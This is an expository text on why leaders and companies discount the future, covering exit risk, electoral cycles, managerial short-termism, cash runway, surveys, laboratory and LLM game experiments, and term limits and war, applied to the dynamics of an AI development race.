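Citizens live with a government's decisions long after it leaves office, and a company may outlast many chief executives. Leaders may also need to impress voters or investors who see only part of what they do. Either a short tenure or the need to impress can lead even a patient person to *short-termism*, which means giving up long-run value for results that show sooner.

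### The risk of losing office

*Exit risk* is the yearly chance that a leader loses office, a manager loses the job or a company runs out of money. Added to pure impatience, it gives the *effective discount rate* of someone who cares only about their own time in the job. Most leaders probably care somewhat about what follows. If r is impatience, h is exit risk and k is the weight a leader gives to results after leaving (from 0 for none to 1 for full weight), a payoff t years away counts for

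e^(−rt) × [e^(−ht) + k(1 − e^(−ht))].

The first term in the brackets is the chance of still being in office when the payoff arrives. The second is the chance of having left by then, multiplied by k.

A leader who discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and has no risk of losing office, gives a payoff 15 years away a weight of 0.64. If the risk of losing office is 15 percent a year, the leader stays just under seven years on average and has only about a one in ten chance of lasting 15. The weight then drops to 0.07 if the leader doesn't care what happens after leaving, or to 0.35 if the leader values those later results half as much as results while in office.

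| Delay | No exit risk | 15% exit risk, no concern for what follows | 15% exit risk, half weight after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 15 years | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 30 years | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.21 |

Leaders who care even partly about what happens after they leave office would wait much longer than those who don't. In the earlier break-even table, an actor with a 3 percent discount rate would wait up to 82 years for a thousandfold expansion. Adding the exit risk cuts this to 14 years for a leader who cares only about their own time in office, and to 59 years for one who gives later results half weight.

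The formula assumes the same risk of leaving office every year, so a payoff counts gradually less the later it arrives. For a president in a final term, a payoff has nearly full weight if it arrives the week before they leave, but a weight of only k if it arrives the week after.

The economist Mancur Olson used similar reasoning in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) to explain why some dictators govern better than others. He compares roving bandits, who plunder a place and move on, with a "stationary bandit", a warlord who settles down and steals through regular taxes. The stationary bandit will collect a share of whatever his subjects produce later, so he gains by protecting them and leaving them enough to invest. If he expects to lose power soon, he gains more by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes he would collect from it before then. He also then has less reason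 to repay his debts or protect the currency.

Suppose a ruler could seize a factory and sell its machinery for $50 million, or leave it alone and collect $3 million a year in taxes. If he discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects to rule forever, he values the taxes at $100 million and leaves the factory alone. If he also has a 15 percent chance each year of leaving power, the taxes are worth only $17 million to him. He would seize the factory once that chance passes 3 percent a year.

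A long horizon does not make a ruler generous, however. Olson argues that a secure autocrat still sets whatever tax rate raises the most money. If that rate is one third, collecting the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. He accepts this because he bears only a third of the loss. Such a ruler might protect AI development until it produced abundance, then keep as much of that wealth as he could. He could not reliably promise to share more, because no court in the country could overrule him.

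Olson concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats. But in a secure democracy the legal system outlasts its leaders, which lets people sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. An agreement to share distant gains from AI would therefore depend less on any one leader's patience if courts could enforce it.

### Leaders with little left to lose

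Expecting to lose office can also change a leader's attitude to risk. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model foreign military intervention by a head of government who knows much more than the public about how it is likely to go. Citizens have to judge the leader largely by results, and their main punishment is removal from office. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars by leaders who would otherwise stay in office. But a leader who is already likely to be removed has little more to lose if a war goes badly, and may start or prolong one in the hope that victory will keep them in office.

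In an invented example, a leader can take a gamble with a 20 percent chance of success. The country gains 10 and the leader stays in office if it succeeds, but the country loses 10 and the leader's career ends if it fails. On average, the country loses 6. A leader who cares only about staying in office will refuse the gamble if their chance of staying without it is 60 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, they will accept, however much the country could lose.

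For this reason, a crash program to overtake a rival in AI or a daring peace offer could appeal to a failing leader. Either would have to show results before the leader lost power. An agreement whose benefits arrive in 15 years cannot save a leader who faces an election next autumn, unless signing it is itself popular.

### Elections and hidden investment

Leaders who expect to win reelection have a different reason to prefer early results. The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known model of this problem in 1975. *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) presents a later version that divides each term of office into two halves. In this model, lower unemployment raises inflation, which persists until a government accepts higher unemployment to bring it down. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, and they judge the government on the term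 just ended. They may give the early part of the term less weight as their memories fade, and they ignore what will follow the election.

A government that wants only to win chooses unemployment of

- ab(π₁ + π₂) in the first half of the term, and
- abπ₂ in the second half.

Here π₁ and π₂ are inflation in each half, a is the effect of unemployment on inflation, and b is the voters' dislike of inflation. Inflation and unemployment are both measured from the levels voters like best. The government accepts more unemployment early because this lowers inflation in both halves, then stimulates the economy as the election approaches. These formulas apply when voters remember both halves equally well, so the cycle can occur without fading memories, as long as voters ignore the harm that comes after they vote.

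Nordhaus's example uses a natural unemployment rate of 6 percent, an ideal rate of 4 percent and a = 0.8. With b = 0.4, which represents a strong dislike of inflation, unemployment settles at about 6.6 percent in the first half of each term and 5.4 percent in the second. Inflation stays around 4 points above its ideal level. Unemployment still averages 6 percent, which a government with a longer horizon could have had without the extra inflation.

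Nordhaus stresses that the same temptation affects any decision with costs now and benefits later, such as cleaning up toxic waste. Dubois (2016) recounts in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* that early tests of Nordhaus's economic predictions gave mixed results. Alesina and Roubini, in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, generally rejected his predictions for output and unemployment.

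One weakness of his model is that voters never learn. Well-informed voters who looked ahead would see through a boom timed for an election, so governments would have no reason to create one. Later economists therefore assumed that voters look ahead but know less than the government. In *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles* (Rogoff and Sibert, 1988), voters learn only after a delay how competently the government has been managing its budget, so it can set taxes too low before an election to look competent.

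*Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (Bonfiglioli and Gancia, 2013) applies this idea to long-term investment. Voters see how well things are going, but cannot tell how much of this reflects the leader's ability and how much comes from neglecting the future. Cutting hidden investment improves present results, which makes the leader look more able. Voters expect these cuts and allow for them, so on average the cuts win no extra votes. But a leader who invested properly would look worse than one who did not, because voters would assume that both had cut investment.

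Better monitoring can help, though Bonfiglioli and Gancia point out that voters have little reason to monitor more closely when they can already predict what the leader will do. Uncertainty also helps. When luck strongly affects results, voters learn less about the leader's ability from them, so the leader gains less by improving them artificially, but also has less reason to work hard.

The model also gives an argument for one-term limits, which remove the temptation to impress voters. This seems to conflict with the tenure example, in which leaving office sooner makes a leader less patient. Both can be true because the effect of a term limit depends on k, the weight a leader puts on what happens after leaving. With no election left to win, a leader who cares about the country's future may invest more, but one who does not care has no reason to invest. Term limits also reduce effort and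 force voters to give up good leaders, so Bonfiglioli and Gancia recommend them only in limited circumstances.

### Managers who watch the share price

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, had found the same trap in companies. In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting investments that outsiders cannot distinguish from ordinary running costs, but doing so lowers next year's earnings.

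They would have no reason to do this if they planned to keep all their shares. Stein assumes that they will sell a fraction w at today's price. The resulting *hurdle rate*, the lowest expected return at which they will approve an investment, is

[(1 + r)/(1 − w)] × (1 + wα/r) − 1,

where r is the discount rate on the company's shares. The last term, α, is the amount by which one extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast for each later year. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

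| Fraction of shares sold now (w) | Hurdle rate if α = 0 | Hurdle rate if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 16% | 27% |
| 10% | 22% | 47% |
| 20% | 38% | 93% |

The managers of a hypothetical company will sell 10 percent of their shares, with α at 0.2. They have four hidden projects, each costing $10 million this year and paying off once, next year, with returns of 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent. Shareholders would want all four, but the managers approve only the last because the others return less than their 47 percent hurdle. Rejecting those three adds $30 million to current earnings but gives up $39 million next year, worth about $35.5 million today, which leaves the company $5.5 million poorer.

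Investors know that managers in this position cut projects, so they subtract $30 million from reported earnings before making their forecasts. If the managers then approve all four projects, reported earnings come in $30 million lower than usual, and investors, who cannot see why, conclude that the business has weakened. They cut their forecast for every later year by $6 million, which reduces the company's market value by $60 million. Better results would eventually correct the mistake, but by then the managers would have sold shares at the lower price. The managers therefore do better to keep cutting projects, even though everyone would gain if they could prove that they had stopped.

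Besides a planned sale, managers might care about today's share price because their pay depends on it, they fear a takeover, or they need to issue new shares. Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who thought such pressure was healthy because it stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money. Stein accepts that pressure can eliminate bad projects, but doubts that it will eliminate only those when investors cannot see inside a company.

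His model also shows why managers may still be short-termist even if their company's share price rises after it announces an investment. If managers approve only projects with exceptionally high returns, any project they announce should be very good news. They are also least likely to cut large, visible investments, since investors can allow for their cost. An AI company might keep building data centers while shortening the safety tests that outsiders find hard to observe.

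Young companies feel less of this pressure over earnings because their current losses reveal little about what they will earn later. In the table, they are closer to the column with α = 0. But investors may judge them on growth instead. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between growth and profit margins, and whose investors can shift their attention between the two. When investors reward growth, managers may readily sacrifice profits and still neglect work that takes years to bring in customers.

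### Running out of cash

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing can wait as long as they like because development costs them nothing, but real developers have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. A company's *cash burn* is how much more cash it spends than it takes in over a period, and its *runway* is how long it can keep operating before it must raise more money.

Alder, a hypothetical AI company, has $6 billion in cash and burns $4 billion a year, so its cash will last 18 months. It could rush out a system in 12 months that would be worth $25 billion to its owners on release, or spend 24 months on a safer one worth $40 billion. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, these are worth $22.6 billion and $32.7 billion today. Alder would build the safer system if it had enough cash to last the 24 months.

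The slower plan requires new money before month 18. If Alder fails to raise it, the company closes and its owners get nothing. With a 60 percent chance of raising the money, the slower plan is worth only $19.6 billion, so Alder rushes. It would need a 69 percent chance to choose the slower plan. More patient owners would make little difference, since even with a discount rate of zero they would need a 62.5 percent chance. Alder rushes because it might not survive the slower plan, although from outside it looks like a company that does not care about the future.

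The calculation leaves out the cost of raising new money, which would make waiting less attractive. Stein cites an argument by the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf that selling shares is expensive because buyers suspect the company knows something they don't. He adds that managers who expect to sell new shares later will start inflating earnings well before the sale, so the prospect of running out of money can distort a company's decisions while it still has plenty of cash.

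Slowing down might also save money. If the slower plan reduced Alder's cash burn to $2.4 billion a year, its cash would last 30 months and it could finish without new investors. An agreement to pace development would help companies survive if it reduced their computing costs, but endanger them if it delayed their income while most of their bills continued.

Competition for investors makes a lead valuable in itself. Suppose investors prefer to back the company in front, so Alder has an 80 percent chance of raising the money if it is ahead of its rivals and a 40 percent chance if it is behind. The slower plan is then worth $26.2 billion to Alder if it is ahead and $13.1 billion if it is behind, even if customers would pay the same for the finished product. With these numbers, the leader can choose the slower, safer plan, but a company that has fallen behind will rush.

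Each company therefore has a reason to speed up before it next raises money, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive. If they all speed up, their ranking may not change, but they will have spent their cash faster. Investors could remove this incentive by funding several companies on equal terms, or by rewarding evidence of safety instead of a lead.

### What lengthens a horizon

Legacy is one reason a leader might care about what happens after their tenure. Olson thinks it helps explain why people once valued royal dynasties, even though a king's son was unlikely to be the best ruler. A king who expected his son to inherit had a reason to look after the country's future. Elected leaders may care about their reputations or their grandchildren in the same way, which raises k in the tenure formula. But a leader who wants to be remembered for bringing about AGI may rush to achieve it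 before leaving office.

Political parties usually outlive their leaders, and a party that expects to compete in many elections has more to lose from a bad reputation. Rogoff and Sibert's model partly supports this. If parties have finite horizons, voters' expectations in equilibrium cannot depend on how much a party has cheated in the past, so a good record earns no trust. A party with no known end date could have a reputation to protect.

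Nordhaus shows, however, that even a party with a zero discount rate, which wants power only to carry out its program, will move some benefits from after one election to just before the next. The party loses almost nothing by its own standards and improves its chance of winning, which it needs to do to carry out its program.

Company founders who control the votes can protect themselves from takeovers and dismissal. Stein treats takeover defenses and large cash reserves as ways to escape investors' scrutiny, and both would lower w in his formula. A founder with secure control and no plans to sell can accept a poor share price for years. But a founder whose company will soon run out of cash must still persuade outsiders to fund its computing, and voting control doesn't remove the founder's own wish to beat a rival.

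The share price can reward managers for looking ahead. Froot, Perold and Stein (1991), in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, point out that traders can profit from an investment without holding the shares until it pays off. At a 10 percent discount rate, $100 due in 15 years adds about $22 to a company's value today. Once the market recognizes this, a shareholder who plans to sell next week gains as much as one who will hold until the money arrives.

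This protection fails in Stein's model, where shareholders cannot see some investments and the share price therefore cannot reflect them. It is also weaker when trading unrelated to a company's prospects moves the price. Froot and his coauthors argue that such volatility could raise the cost of capital, which makes distant payoffs worth less. Still, a company with visible, believable plans can benefit now from profits that are decades away. A president cannot sell shares in the country's prosperity in 2041, and benefits from it today only if voters give credit in advance.

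## Surveys and experiments on how decision-makers treat the future

Researchers have studied former legislators, sitting members of parliament and company executives because they resemble presidents and prime ministers in some respect, and presidents and prime ministers do not answer surveys about their discount rates. Researchers have also run laboratory experiments in which students or paid volunteers play simplified versions of the strategic problem.

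### Patience among American policy-makers

Few studies have reached officials as senior as those in *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017). The researchers recruited 95 Americans who had spent an average of 22 years in work connected with trade policy, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and executives of companies that trade abroad. To measure patience, they gave each person 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. People scored higher the more often they chose to wait.

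The group was more patient on average than the students and members of the public in earlier studies, but its members varied widely, with clusters at both extremes. Neither payment was immediate, so the test mostly left out present bias. The wait was also very short. A person with a discount rate of 10 percent a year needs only about 80 cents extra to wait another month for $100, and someone who insists on $2 extra discounts at about 27 percent a year, so the bother of keeping track of a later payment could look like steep discounting.

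Everyone then read about a trade agreement that would work better the more countries joined and complied. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish violators, and the rest read that the treaty had no formal penalties. At first, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60 percent. They then learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of failing to comply, and that this could damage its credibility. Only 36 still put their chance of signing above 60 percent, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points.

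Formal penalties added only about 3 points to the drop, which could easily be chance. A large difference in patience (two standard deviations) was associated with an extra drop of about 11 points, even after Hafner-Burton and colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk. But researchers can't assign patience at random, so some other trait may explain the link.

A simple example shows why patient people might be more reluctant to sign. Suppose a country earns 3 a year while a deal holds, 5 in the year it breaks the deal, and 1 a year after its partners stop cooperating. Staying out is worth 2 a year. If its leaders expect to keep the deal for three years and break it in the fourth, signing is better than staying out only if they discount the future at more than about 14 percent a year. More patient leaders stay out because they give more weight to the long period of bad relations afterward.

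An agreement to share the wealth from AI would make this problem acute, because no president can guarantee that successors will honor a promise about 2045. The officials who care most about 2045 may be the most troubled by that, but the promises they did make would be more credible. The survey covered only trade, and it reminded all respondents about lost credibility, which may have made them more cautious.

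### Politicians and the people who elect them

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to sitting politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task measured how much a future investment had to be worth before people would wait two years for it. The averages below come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* and use the study's own scale, on which a higher figure means less patience.

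| | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 14.31 | 14.63 |
| Belgium | 14.03 | 14.03 |
| Canada | 13.81 | 14.85 |
| Israel | 16.64 | 15.80 |

The average time preferences of politicians and citizens are only about 2 percent apart and their margins of error overlap, although Sheffer and colleagues describe the politicians' preferences as distinct. The gap between Israeli and Canadian politicians is almost nine times as large as the gap between politicians and citizens. On this evidence, elected office does not attract unusually impatient people.

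Elections might still make patient people act impatiently. Some randomly chosen respondents answered a version of the question that involved an election. The politicians in this group wanted a slightly higher payoff to wait, 14.65 compared with 14.00 for the other politicians. Nordhaus's theory of electoral cycles would suggest a difference in this direction, but the analysis covered only 211 politicians, and their answers are consistent with no effect or with one more than twice as large. An imaginary election also probably worries politicians less than a real one.

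Politicians differed more clearly from citizens in a task that had little to do with patience. Participants read about a $500 million loan program that had not recovered all its money, then chose whether to spend another $100 million on it. Among politicians, 84 percent voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Continuing could have been reasonable, since officials in the scenario expected the extra money to recover the losses. But a government that has already spent heavily on a national AI program might keep racing out of the same reluctance to give up, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a short time horizon.

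### What executives say about their own companies

Executives seem to require higher returns on investments than politicians do. Poterba and Summers (1995) found in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* that large American companies typically set hurdle rates above their shareholders' past returns and far above the returns on corporate debt. Many chief executives also believed that their foreign competitors looked further ahead. A high hurdle rate does not prove impatience, though. An executive may set one because subordinates exaggerate their projects' prospects, or because the company has too few good managers to run every worthwhile project.

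Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked financial executives about the choice at the center of Stein's model. Most said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. A majority said they would delay a worthwhile project if starting it meant missing the quarter's target. People rarely invent such unflattering answers, so the temptation is probably real, but the answers do not show how much value executives would give up.

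Gormsen and Huber's *Corporate Discount Rates* uses what managers tell investors on conference calls. Companies' discount rates follow the cost of capital, but far less closely than finance textbooks assume, and the gap between the two widened as capital became cheaper over recent decades. Cheaper capital may therefore do less than expected to make companies patient. Managers choose their words carefully on these calls, but they would have little reason to invent a high discount rate.

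### Cooperation when the game may continue

In repeated games, experimenters can vary how long a relationship is likely to last by setting the probability, known to the players, that a computer ends the game after each round. In theory, a 90 percent chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. But this probability represents something closer to exit risk than to impatience, because players are equally eager to be paid soon in every version of the game.

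Early results were mixed. Palfrey and Rosenthal found in 1994 that repetition made people contribute more to a shared good, "but not by much", as Tingley recounts in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Dal Bó produced clearer evidence in 2005 by comparing games of a fixed, known length with games that lasted equally long on average but could always continue. The chance of continuing raised cooperation, not simply the larger number of rounds.

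Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the results of many such experiments in a 2018 survey. Cooperation generally became more common as another round became more likely, but it was far from certain even where theory allows it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that in Dal Bó and Fréchette's own earlier experiments, cooperation emerged only when players had reason to value future payoffs quite highly. Cooperating is risky because the other player may not do the same, and the risk may not seem worth taking when the threat of punishment is only just strong enough. Two AI companies that are barely patient enough to cooperate in a formal model would therefore probably fail to do so in practice.

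### A longer future can also bring conflict

Tingley tested the argument that a declining power has more reason to attack if it cares about the future. Pairs of students divided a dollar in each round. Player A proposed a split, which Player B could accept or reject. Rejecting it started a "war" that cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning a war rose from 30 percent in the first round to 70 percent in later rounds, so B knew that A was about to become stronger.

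In some sessions, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round, and fighting at once was worth $2.13 to B on average. Accepting was worth at most $1.56, even if A gave up the entire first dollar, because A would have no reason to offer more than 24 cents a round once it was stronger. In the other sessions, the chance of continuing was 30 percent. Fighting was worth 80 cents, and B did at least as well by accepting any offer of 73 cents or more.

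In theory, B should reject every first-round offer in the longer games and accept a generous one in the shorter games. The 36 students in each version did not always follow this pattern. The table shows the share of first-round offers they rejected in the second half of the session, when they knew the game better.

| Offer to B | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
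| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| 50 cents or more | 45% | 61% |
| 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference for all offers could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers is too large for chance to explain. Many rejections in the shorter games responded to stingy offers, which averaged 63 cents. In the first half of the session, the overall rejection rates were almost identical, at 55 and 54 percent, which suggests that the students learned by playing that it was safer to fight early.

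A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI is in B's position, and a longer horizon could make it more dangerous. But Tingley's game has no equivalent of the abundance payoff, because the sum to divide never grows, and a war costs each side only a fifth of one round's money. A player who could lose far more by fighting would have much more reason to accept a poor offer.

### Deadlines in a military crisis

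Time pressure may also affect which options people consider. In the doctoral dissertation *Shifting Horizons*, Dvir (2021) asked 1,100 Americans online how they would protect a military base in Afghanistan that had been under attack for six months. Some participants were told that a senior official would visit at the end of the month, and others that the visit was about eight months away. They first made a shortlist from seven policies, whose chances of success by the deadline ranged from 55 to 85 percent, and then chose one.

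People with the later deadline kept slightly more policies on their shortlists, an average of 3.36 compared with 3.21, but the difference could be due to chance. The deadline mattered more when the most promising policy did harm outside the period in question. People were about 39 percent likely to keep a policy that would work by the end of the month but had bad results later, compared with over 60 percent for one that would work in eight months but had bad results at first. People already thinking about the later date seemed more willing to accept trouble in the meantime.

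The two groups differed less in their final choices. When the policy with an 85 percent chance of success had a drawback in the other period, most people in both groups preferred one with an 80 percent chance and no such drawback. They chose it 76 percent of the time with the early deadline and 70 percent with the later one. Changing the available policies had a much larger effect. In a separate comparison, adding one with far fewer casualties reduced support for the most promising policy by 47 percentage points.

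Dvir set a deadline for the task, and the participants had no careers at stake. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when someone directs their attention to an earlier or later date, rather than how leaders behave when they expect to be out of office by then. Still, it suggests that policymakers facing a short deadline might rule out an agreement to slow AI development before comparing it carefully with the alternatives, because its drawbacks come now and its benefits come later.

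### An AI race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people take part in a simulated AI race online. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, at 2 or 2.4 a round compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development.

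The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han set this maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs.

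The incentives are easier to see in a race of exactly nine rounds. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, 60 and 90 percent, players do much better if both stay safe than if both race throughout. But a player can win the whole prize from a rival who always stays safe by choosing just one unsafe round, which carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. The temptation to do this is nearly as strong at 90 percent as at 60, which may help explain why people chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference, and had also expected people's general attitudes to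 risk to predict their choices, but they found no sign of either.

They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 84 percent higher if the rival had just been unsafe. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind also seemed to raise the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

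The paper's title puts too much weight on the second result, which only just passes the usual test of statistical significance and fails it when the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more inclined to take another risk. Fernández Domingos and Han present these findings as exploratory and warn that they do not isolate cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

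All the pairs faced the same rule for ending the race, and only the maximum risk differed, so the experiment cannot show whether a shorter horizon leads to more racing. It does offer tentative evidence for another explanation of the same behavior, because people reacted to their rivals even though nothing had made them less patient. A company that cuts its safety testing after a competitor's release may be afraid of losing rather than impatient.

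The winner may also fare worse in the game, and everyone else better, than in a real AI race. A setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ends both firms' profits. If players had been able to ruin each other, they might have been more careful or trusted each other even less.

### Language models as players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered AI models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alongside simple programmed strategies. Unlike the AI race experiment, they varied the horizon, and they told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

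| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs in these tournaments, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation only if the match has at least a 50 percent chance of continuing. Gemini cooperated in most rounds above that threshold and almost never below it, which fits the theory well. GPT-4o mini did the opposite and cooperated most when matches were shortest. After each phase, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared.

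Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now well out of date, so the exact figures mean little. The contrast between the two models is still striking because they received identical instructions. In their written reasons for their moves, both often mentioned how long the match might last, but only one adjusted its play accordingly.

Newer models differ just as much in the AI race game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that people chose unsafe development in 56 percent of the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 chose it in 33 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent and GPT-5-nano in 17 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The race ended by the same rule for models and people, so these differences do not reflect different horizons either.

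Some models may not track the game correctly. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. More capable models would presumably do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that the model calculated its consequences.

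The wording of the instructions can also reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when it trailed and 20 percent when it led. When the instructions described its company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, the rates were 50 percent when it trailed and 63 percent when it led. A government that used such a model to simulate a rival's decisions could get either result, depending on how it described the rival.

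### Applying the results to heads of state

Hafner-Burton and colleagues' test, a choice between $100 soon and more money later, measures a person's own impatience. It doesn't capture the risk of losing office, because a senator who loses an election would still receive the money. A leader with a low discount rate could therefore score as very patient and still ignore the distant gains from AI, if they were likely to lose office and didn't care what happened afterward.

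People discount small sums and short delays especially steeply, so a test with $100 and a one-month wait may overstate how impatient a minister is about AI abundance. People also discount losses less steeply than gains, so someone who sees AI mainly as a future danger might show more patience than someone who sees it as a future windfall.

Leaders may well react to changes in the same direction as everyone else. Dvir cites a 2020 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that elites and the public respond very similarly to experimental treatments. Tingley sees no clear reason why an experienced official would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from a student. If they are right, laboratory experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect on governments than to its size.

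A group's average patience is a poor guide to any one president's starting level. Patience varied widely in the group that Hafner-Burton and colleagues studied, and they concluded from this that a decision may depend a great deal on who takes part in it.

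## Statistical and historical evidence on elections, tenure and foreign policy

Heads of government seldom take part in experiments, so researchers rely on public records of when leaders faced elections, when the law required them to step down, and which wars and treaties they entered. With these records, they can compare leaders who had years left in office with leaders who did not. However, elections and term limits are not randomly assigned, and a president in a final term differs from a new one in ways other than patience. Some studies link short horizons to aggression, while others link them to cooperation.

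### Wars and the electoral calendar

A leader who expects voters to punish a costly war has good reason to avoid one just before an election. Gaubatz's *Election Cycles and War* (1991) examined 200 years of conflicts and found that democracies tended to get into more wars early in the electoral cycle and fewer late in it. Gaubatz's later book, *Elections and War*, reports significantly fewer wars in the run-up to elections than at other times, even though public attitudes toward conflict varied.

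Leaders may only be postponing wars until after elections. The political scientist Auerswald gives the example of Vietnam, where Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1964 to escalate but waited until early 1965, after the November election, to announce and carry out the decision. A count of wars by date cannot distinguish this kind of delay from restraint. Gaubatz himself thought it plausible that elections discourage war in the short run but make it more likely or more severe in the long run.

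Gaubatz's pattern also holds whichever side started the war. This is hard to explain only by leaders choosing when to fight, because a foreign attacker has no need to wait for another country's election. One possible explanation is that a government close to an election gives in to demands it would otherwise resist, so the war never happens. Gaubatz warned that the pattern alone could not show what leaders or citizens wanted.

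*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) reviews several studies in which US presidents were more likely to take military action shortly before an election, perhaps hoping for a surge of patriotic support. One of these studies, by Hess and Orphanides, covers 1953 to 1988. The chance of war in a given year was about 60 percent when there was a recession and the president was not in a final term, and about 30 percent otherwise. The period includes only seven presidents and a handful of recessions, so one or two different decisions could have changed the result substantially.

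The two sets of findings may partly concern different events. Gaubatz counted wars, which can become long and expensive, while some of the American studies counted any visible use of force. A leader might gain votes from a brief show of force just before an election but lose them over a long ground war.

In parliamentary systems the date of the next election is often unknown, since a prime minister can call one early and parliament can bring down the government. *Flexible Election Timing and International Conflict* (2013) therefore estimates how likely an election was at each point in time in 17 advanced parliamentary democracies between the 1950s and 2001, and uses these estimates to test the theory that expecting an election makes a government more peaceful. Such estimates come closer than a fixed calendar to what a prime minister knows. But a prime minister can call an election because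 affairs abroad are calm, so calm may lead to elections rather than result from expecting them.

### Presidents who cannot run again

Term limits avoid that problem because the law fixes the date in advance. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) collected the term limits of 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 and combined them with records of conflict between states to investigate why democracies so rarely fight each other.

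The table shows the chance that two countries will have a militarized dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force, in a given year. The figures come from *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015), which uses the same data. The estimates account for distance, alliances, shared borders and military strength. The ranges are based on the published standard errors.

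| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% | 0.08–0.24% |
| Two democracies, with a leader in the first of two permitted terms | 0.24% | 0.12–0.36% |
| Two democracies, with a leader who cannot run again | 0.53% | 0.31–0.75% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% | 0.49–0.65% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.63% | 0.32–0.94% |

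Two democracies are more than three times as likely to have a dispute if one of their leaders cannot run again, which makes a dispute about as likely as between two autocracies. The risk is still small, at about 2 percent per pair over four years, compared with 0.6 percent for democracies without term limits. It is also hard to estimate, because at 0.53 percent a year, a thousand years of relations between such pairs would produce only about five disputes.

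Countries with term limits may differ from other democracies in ways that affect conflict. Comparing first terms with final terms is more convincing, because the leaders serve under the same kind of constitution. But second-term presidents have already won reelection and have more experience of foreign affairs, and either could make them bolder.

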